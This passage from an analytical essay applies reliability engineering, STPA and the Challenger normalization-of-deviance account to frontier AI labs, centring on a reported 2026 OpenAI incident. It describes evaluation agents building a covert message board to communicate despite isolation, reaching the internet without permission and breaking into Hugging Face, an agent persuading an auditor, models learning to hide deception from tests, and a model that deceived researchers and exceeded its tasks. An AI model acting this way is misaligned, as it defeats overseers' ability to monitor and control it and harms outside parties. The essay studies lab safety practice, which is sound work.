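Leveson and colleagues also thought that the classic HROs were poor counterexamples to Perrow because their work was less complex and less tightly coupled than the Berkeley group had claimed. Perrow had already said that the rules for separating aircraft reduce complexity and coupling, and air traffic control also divides the sky into sectors that hardly interact. In peacetime, a carrier can delay its aircraft or send them elsewhere. Calling off a landing nearly always makes things safer on a carrier,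 but it can be dangerous at a busy airport, where pilots who did so have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

Postponing a model's release resembles the carrier case, but shutting down a model that hospitals or a lab's own security staff already rely on may be more like the airport case.

This criticism of the HRO cases is partly encouraging for labs. Perrow placed whole industries on his chart, whereas Leveson and her co-authors point out that engineers choose how closely to connect the parts of each design. If they are right, a lab can make its work less tightly coupled, and the changes Maas proposed are ordinary engineering decisions that involve trade-offs.

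### STAMP and STPA

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It uses the feedback to form a process model, a picture of the process's current state, and chooses the next command based on that model. Its task is to keep the process within safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Controllers also supervise other controllers, in a hierarchy that runs from the software in a machine up through managers to regulators.

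In STAMP, an accident happens when this control is inadequate. A command may be missing or late, or the process model may be wrong. The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island, for instance, gave the operators a wrong process model.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of searching for such faults before an accident. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that lead to losses. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied these steps to a scenario from an earlier paper, in which an AI company lets an AI agent that it does not fully trust run experiments on its secret code.

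Mylius first chose a loss to prevent (theft of the company's intellectual property) and a hazard that could lead to it (the agent sending sensitive data outside the company). He then mapped who could command whom and what feedback each received. The team responsible for the safeguards was one of the controllers and could shut the agent down.

In the third step, he considered four ways each command could be unsafe. The team might fail to shut down the agent during a theft, shut it down when there was no theft, act too late, or keep it off for too long. In the fourth step, he explained how these mistakes could happen. In his scenario for a late shutdown, the team detects an attempted theft but lets the agent finish an urgent project under closer monitoring. The team wrongly believes the monitoring will be enough, the company underestimates the harm a theft would do, and the security staff have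 no authority to overrule the heads of research. The agent gets the code out even though the detection system worked.

The analysis found several causes that the earlier paper's safety argument had not spelled out, including a human auditor whom the agent persuades to approve suspicious work. But that argument was only a sketch, so it was easy to improve on. Mylius analysed a design on paper and left out everything that happens before deployment. He accepted that other systematic methods might find the same causes. STPA doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is, and a company that uses it to learn that managers could override a shutdown must still find a way to prevent this.

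Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to a generic frontier lab reconstructed from public documents. The documents described a power to pause or restrict AI agents inside the company without identifying who held it, although they did name somebody who could expand an agent's deployment. Labs may well have given someone the power to pause or restrict agents without saying so publicly. The researchers also found that a stop order could come too late. Anthropic and OpenAI have described reviewing their agents' work after each session ends, by which time a colleague may already have accepted the agent's code.

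A lab could answer these concrete questions, so they are more useful than a general instruction to defer to expertise. But the researchers had no access to a real lab's records, so they could not confirm that any of the failures occur. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, think STPA suits AI better than older methods of hazard analysis, which work best when a machine does not learn and its failures come from broken parts. They call its use an open question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that could match people across most kinds of work.

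### What the classic organizations had

La Porte and Consolini wrote that organizations like those the Berkeley group studied work with "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their operations and with stable processes. According to Leveson and colleagues, air traffic control had hardly changed in thirty years, and aircraft carriers adopted inventions such as the steam catapult slowly. A frontier lab, by contrast, replaces its main technology with each new model. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an upgrade can make safeguards out of date overnight, because the lab tuned its monitoring to the previous model's behaviour.

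Safety was also close to being the purpose of the classic organizations. Air traffic control exists to keep aircraft apart, and a carrier on a peacetime exercise can cancel flying in bad weather and lose little. The researchers did not study carriers in wartime, when they have other goals. A lab always has other goals, and if it waits, a rival may release first. But the lab may gain less by hurrying than it expects. When Leveson's group modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, trying to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent and made the resulting design much less safe. The time saved was small mostly because hurrying caused extra rework.

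Labs also lack a full description of what their product should do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses this problem in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He had worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for the *Parker Solar Probe*, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each device had to do and in what conditions. They used detailed models to predict that it would work, and checked those models against measurements from many tests.

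Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had called for hundreds of pages of required behaviours and error tolerances, and Byrnes wrote his essay partly in reply. Byrnes asks what such a specification would look like for an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have specified a cloud computing business for Bezos in 1994, because the idea did not exist yet. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things that nobody had thought to specify.

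Byrnes argues against specifying only what the system must not do, such as break the law, because a capable AI would find loopholes in any list of prohibitions and nobody knows how to make one reliably obey the spirit of even a single rule. This is a strong objection to relying on the AI's own obedience, but a weaker one to constraints that other parts of the system enforce. For example, a lab can require a person to approve every change to its security software even if it cannot describe good behaviour in general, though it must still make sure that the AI cannot get around the requirement or talk the person into approving.

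Finally, an AI system, unlike an aircraft arresting cable, may behave differently when it is being tested. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the engineer's distinction between evident and hidden failures. A driver notices a flat tyre at once but may not discover a flat spare until it is needed. Developers can set traps that tempt a model to deceive them, and if the model falls for one, the failure is evident. If they then train the model to pass such tests, it may learn to hide the deception instead of giving it up, and preoccupation with failure will not help much if developers cannot see the failures.

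### What thirty clean releases prove

The calculation about accidental nuclear detonations also works for AI models if each release has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster, independently of the others. After *n* releases without a disaster, the 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 5 percent. When *n* is large, this bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

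Thirty releases without a disaster rule out only disaster rates above about 10 percent per release. A hundred thousand carrier landings without losing an aircraft rule out loss rates above 0.003 percent. To rule out a disaster rate above 1 in 10,000 from its record alone, a lab would need 30,000 releases without a disaster, which would take 2,500 years at one a month.

Even the 10 percent figure depends on treating successive models as independent trials of the same thing, which they are not. Each model can do more than the last and often gets access to more tools and data. A lab also reuses its training methods and safeguards, so a flaw that has done no harm in thirty models may be present in all of them and cause harm only in a more capable one. And some releases may look clean only because the harm is slow to appear. The next model could be safer than its predecessors, but their record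 cannot establish that.

Byrnes compares the problem to the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe. A gradual approach helps only if somebody understands the process well enough to predict what changes with size.

Labs have much better evidence about smaller, more frequent failures. A widely used model can handle more requests in a day than an aircraft carrier has landings in years, so its developer can measure how often it gives a certain kind of wrong answer and whether a correction works. HRO methods should be most useful for these failures, which are also the ones a lab can most easily tolerate.

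### The case for using the practices anyway

Byrnes still thinks labs should learn from high-reliability engineering. An instrument on the *Parker Solar Probe* had to work on its first trip into the sun's outer atmosphere, which nobody could rehearse, and it did. He expects a similar first time with AGI, when it gets an opportunity to take power irreversibly. He considers the engineers' practices, including close analysis of faults and near misses, "the bare minimum" that would make success very difficult instead of hopeless. He admits he does not know how to apply them to AGI, and he thinks AI companies generally lack the ability, culture, time and even desire to try.

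A commenter on the essay replied that engineers could start with narrower tasks, such as making a model respond correctly to a certain kind of attack 99.99 percent of the time. Vehicle engineers make cars safer without solving every traffic problem. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99 percent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Another commenter hoped that if 99.9 percent of AI copies behave well, they can keep the rest in check. That works only if the copies fail independently, and Kolt and colleagues warn that systems built on the same model may fail together.

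The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme is a good precedent for the narrow approach. It covers only the soundness of submarine hulls and the systems needed to recover from flooding. Leveson and colleagues reported in 2009 that the Navy had had no losses involving hull integrity in the programme's 45 years. They credited the record partly to the programme's limited aim, which seldom conflicts with the Navy's other goals. A lab could run a comparable programme to prevent theft of its models. A programme covering a model's conduct in every situation would be much harder to run, because safety and usefulness often conflict there.

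The MIRI essay, whose author used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, draws a harsher lesson from industry. A well-run refinery will routinely accept, very roughly, a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a given hazard kills one person. Engineers demand far more protection against hazards that could kill many people, and mature industries do not begin operations unless they can guarantee safety with the required confidence. Refineries estimate such small risks using decades of data on equipment failures and detailed models of how one failure leads to another. AI labs have neither for the catastrophes they worry about.

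This is a flattering picture of industry. The essay concedes in a footnote that companies will try almost anything, including motivated reasoning, to avoid a shutdown. In 1979 the nuclear industry ran a plant whose operators could not see the water level in the core. NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, but the astronauts know the risk and agree to it.

The essay compares the median answer from a 2023 survey of AI experts, a 5 to 10 percent chance of human extinction from AI, with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project. Compton decided to quit if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Five percent is about 17,000 times higher. The comparison is rough, as the author admits, because the survey covers a whole field over an unstated period and its numbers are opinions, whereas Compton's colleagues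 could calculate their risk from known physics.

The author thinks humanity should not build superintelligence until it has the expertise to do so safely. A lab that rejects this advice could still follow the ordinary industrial practice of estimating its residual risk, the danger that remains after all its safeguards. The author knew of no major lab that had published such an estimate.

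## How safety standards erode: Challenger and OpenAI in 2026

Even a lab that estimates its residual risk honestly could come to tolerate more of it as each release goes well. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986. She called it the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known departure from safe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong.

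### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

Each shuttle took off with two booster rockets built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against the hot gas inside. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but after some flights engineers found that gas had eroded them. They recorded the damage openly, analysed it and judged it acceptable, and the shuttles kept flying. Later damage was easier to accept because every shuttle had come home. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Vaughan's account and stresses that each safe return came to count as further evidence that the shuttle was safe.

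By the evening of 27 January 1986, *Challenger*'s launch had slipped several times, and the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. Engineers from Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued on an emergency conference call that the O-rings might fail in the cold. NASA was supposed to launch only after somebody had shown that a flight was safe, but on this call the engineers had to show that it was unsafe, and they had only limited data on how the rings behaved in the cold. Managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

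Before the Challenger disaster, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the calculation applied earlier to AI releases, that record rules out only disaster rates above about 12 percent per flight. The eroded O-rings were better evidence of the risk than the safe landings, because they showed that a critical part was not working as designed.

None of this required anyone to break a rule. Vaughan rejected the explanation that managers were "amoral calculators", people who know that a decision is dangerous and make it anyway because they expect to gain from it. Those who approved the launch were competent and believed it was safe, and they heard the objections on the conference call. NASA's engineers even followed part of the first HRO principle, preoccupation with failure, by looking for damage and recording it. But they then used each finding to widen the range of damage they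 would accept.

### Four mechanisms and a way to test for them

Barkett and his co-authors compare *Challenger* with Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They take four mechanisms from earlier research on such disasters and argue that all four now operate in AI labs.

Production pressure, the push to meet schedules or keep up with competitors at the expense of caution, gradually shifts the burden of proof onto whoever wants to wait. Barkett and colleagues think competition among a handful of labs, and between the United States and China, has already caused this shift in AI. Their support is thin, since three of the four works they cite for the shift date from 2018 or earlier, years before ChatGPT existed.

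False assurance from past success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. When a lab's model passes its tests and causes no incident after release, people gain confidence in both the model and the tests, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model.

Structural secrecy occurs when an ordinary division of labour keeps safety information from people who could act on it. At Three Mile Island, for example, the warning about the valve never reached the operators. In a lab, safety researchers, product teams and executives receive different information and have different incentives, and a team that attacks a model to find its faults may have no power over its release.

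Boeing is the clearest case of weakened independent oversight. Its own employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who objected. Meanwhile, Boeing had expanded the power of software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and let it rely on a single sensor. Someone had judged each change acceptable. AI labs likewise write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

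Barkett and his co-authors concede that the three disasters can show how these mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. They chose only organizations that had failed, which is the reverse of the problem with the Berkeley studies. They also admit that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left labs in protest and labs have rewritten their safety policies, which is what drift would produce, but a lab that was learning under difficult conditions might have the same history. AI labs are also more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was, though Barkett and his co-authors doubt that awareness is enough.

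Barkett and his colleagues propose distinguishing drift from learning by tracking how labs revise their safety policies. If a lab is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and make its thresholds stricter or more precise. If its standards are drifting, its revisions should follow competitors' moves, grow more permissive and entrench clauses that let the lab adjust to rivals. The paper does not carry out this test.

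Two revisions at OpenAI show how the test might apply. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The test treats this kind of clause as a sign of drift, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. In August 2026, the company overhauled its controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI described its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. This revision followed both new safety information and weeks of bad publicity, and the test has no category for changes prompted by embarrassment.

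More fundamentally, the test could miss drift that leaves a lab's written policy unchanged. Barkett and his co-authors argue that a lab can complete every safety process and still drift. NASA's standards eroded through engineers' judgements about particular O-rings, and finding that sort of drift requires records of how a lab handled particular warnings.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the July incident

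OpenAI has published such a record for one case. In July 2026, while it was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software, the agents broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not given these tests all the safeguards that protect its products.

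In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board that let agents communicate even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call traced the activity to agents using the message board and decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

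On 5 July, after an internal service failed, the security team opened an incident, made repairs and let the evaluations resume. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, about six weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the alert. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and the company began stopping the evaluation. It connected its agents to the break-in the next day.

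OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. Its technical report, as Axios quotes it, says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter post says they "should have".

A month later, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in Business Standard, reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident. They worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed. The article does not name them, but Times reporters saw the messages.

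According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but needs to improve faster. OpenAI had already slowed some of its AI development.

The employees had worried about the right thing. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in this evaluation. When the company later ran the monitors on records of the incident, it concluded that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

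### Neglected warnings, a normal accident or poor security

A high reliability theorist would see a series of near misses that nobody treated as near misses. The team in May, the staff on call in June and the leaders of the July response each knew part of what was happening, but nobody combined what they knew. Stopping would also have been less disruptive than shutting down a product that customers rely on. Aircraft carriers halt flying over a single lost tool. Perrow's warning about hindsight still applies to this reading, and its strength depends partly on how many similar alerts OpenAI's staff had rightly dismissed in the same weeks.

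Normal accident theory explains some of what happened. OpenAI had not planned for agents with separate tasks to work together, but about 1,200 of them used the message board, according to Jackson and Ford (2026) in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The security team's repairs in July wiped the board as a side effect, and the agents built another within days. Nobody designed these interactions or could readily see them. But Perrow's theory also requires tight coupling. Much of the break-in took place within 13 hours, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, but there was a great deal of slack before that, because staff had six weeks in which they could have stopped the tests. Maas's narrower worry, that people would not recognize a near miss in an AI system when they saw one, fits the record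 better.

Many security experts favour a simpler explanation. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that these experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, called the cause "a combination" of inadequate controls and models that improved faster than the company expected. OpenAI's follow-up tests support the experts' view. Running the same kind of evaluation with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to attack the company's infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

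The emails suggest why the security was poor. Employees had asked for closer monitoring, and executives had responded by citing the release schedule. If the newspaper's account is right, the missing controls were partly a result of production pressure, and the incident looks more like neglected warnings than a technical oversight. A lab would have little use for a theory of organizations if poor security were the whole explanation, because it would just need better engineers.

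Outsiders could check little of this. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate how the models had behaved. Jackson and Ford report that three researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million entries on the message board. They relied on an OpenAI model for much of the work, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the incident. OpenAI also limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not examine the activity its staff had noticed in May. Constantin adds that European reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. Barkett and his colleagues would call this weakened oversight, although oversight of AI labs was never strong.

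### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI did act on some warnings that summer. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), dated 20 July, describes an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, began monitoring whole sessions instead of single actions, and restored limited access. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since. OpenAI published this on the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, so it could evidently stop one model while letting another keep running. Staff had been watching the long-running model closely, but the reasoning monitors did not cover the evaluation.

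After the incident, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop or restart a run. Carlucci and colleagues had been unable to find such rules in the labs' public documents. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. The new rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as NASA was meant to do. The rule will survive only if false alarms are rare, because staff may otherwise learn to dismiss alerts, as hospital nurses do.

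The September reform changed how OpenAI discloses incidents. On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported that some employees had known for weeks that the company's agents had taken over a German wiki site, but that OpenAI had confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it. Nine days later, the company disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October, and announced a process for reporting others. Any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details.

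This could reduce structural secrecy, because a report no longer has to travel up through the team that caused the problem. If the reviewers reject an employee's case, the employee can appeal to senior leadership, whereas Barkett and his colleagues want objections to bypass managers under pressure to release. The process also governs what OpenAI tells the public about an incident, and it does not let the employee who flags the incident stop the work.

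The best evidence of learning at OpenAI is its decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Engineers who raised a comparable objection the night before *Challenger* launched were overruled.

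The decision may have been a smaller sacrifice than it seems. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. A model that ignores instructions is also a bad product. In *OpenAI needs to hit pause*, Albergotti (2026) had argued in August that the company could not survive by selling unreliable AI, which would give it a commercial reason to be safe. His argument works for faults that customers would notice, but the July incident did not affect customers' data or interrupt any product, and most of the harm fell on another company, so OpenAI had little commercial reason to prevent it.

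### The October dismissals

Within days of shelving the model, OpenAI fired three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company accused them of mishandling sensitive information but did not disclose the specific reasons.

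Korbak said the company had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and that this communication had been his job. Wang said the reason the company gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three wrote that colleagues were now "afraid to speak" and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to restrict outside auditors.

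OpenAI rejected this. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that all three had broken its rules more than once, in ways that went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it shared with NPR, OpenAI agreed "strongly" with the letter's recommendations and denied that it dismisses people for raising concerns. It also said it would keep bringing in outside evaluators.

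Nobody outside the company can tell from these statements who is right, and most of its employees probably cannot either. That uncertainty may discourage reporting. A sailor on the flight deck knows that nobody will punish a mistaken halt, but an OpenAI researcher who cannot tell what the three did wrong may decide that talking to an auditor or flagging an incident is too risky. A drop in incidents flagged under the September process could therefore mean either that the models are behaving better or that staff are keeping quiet.
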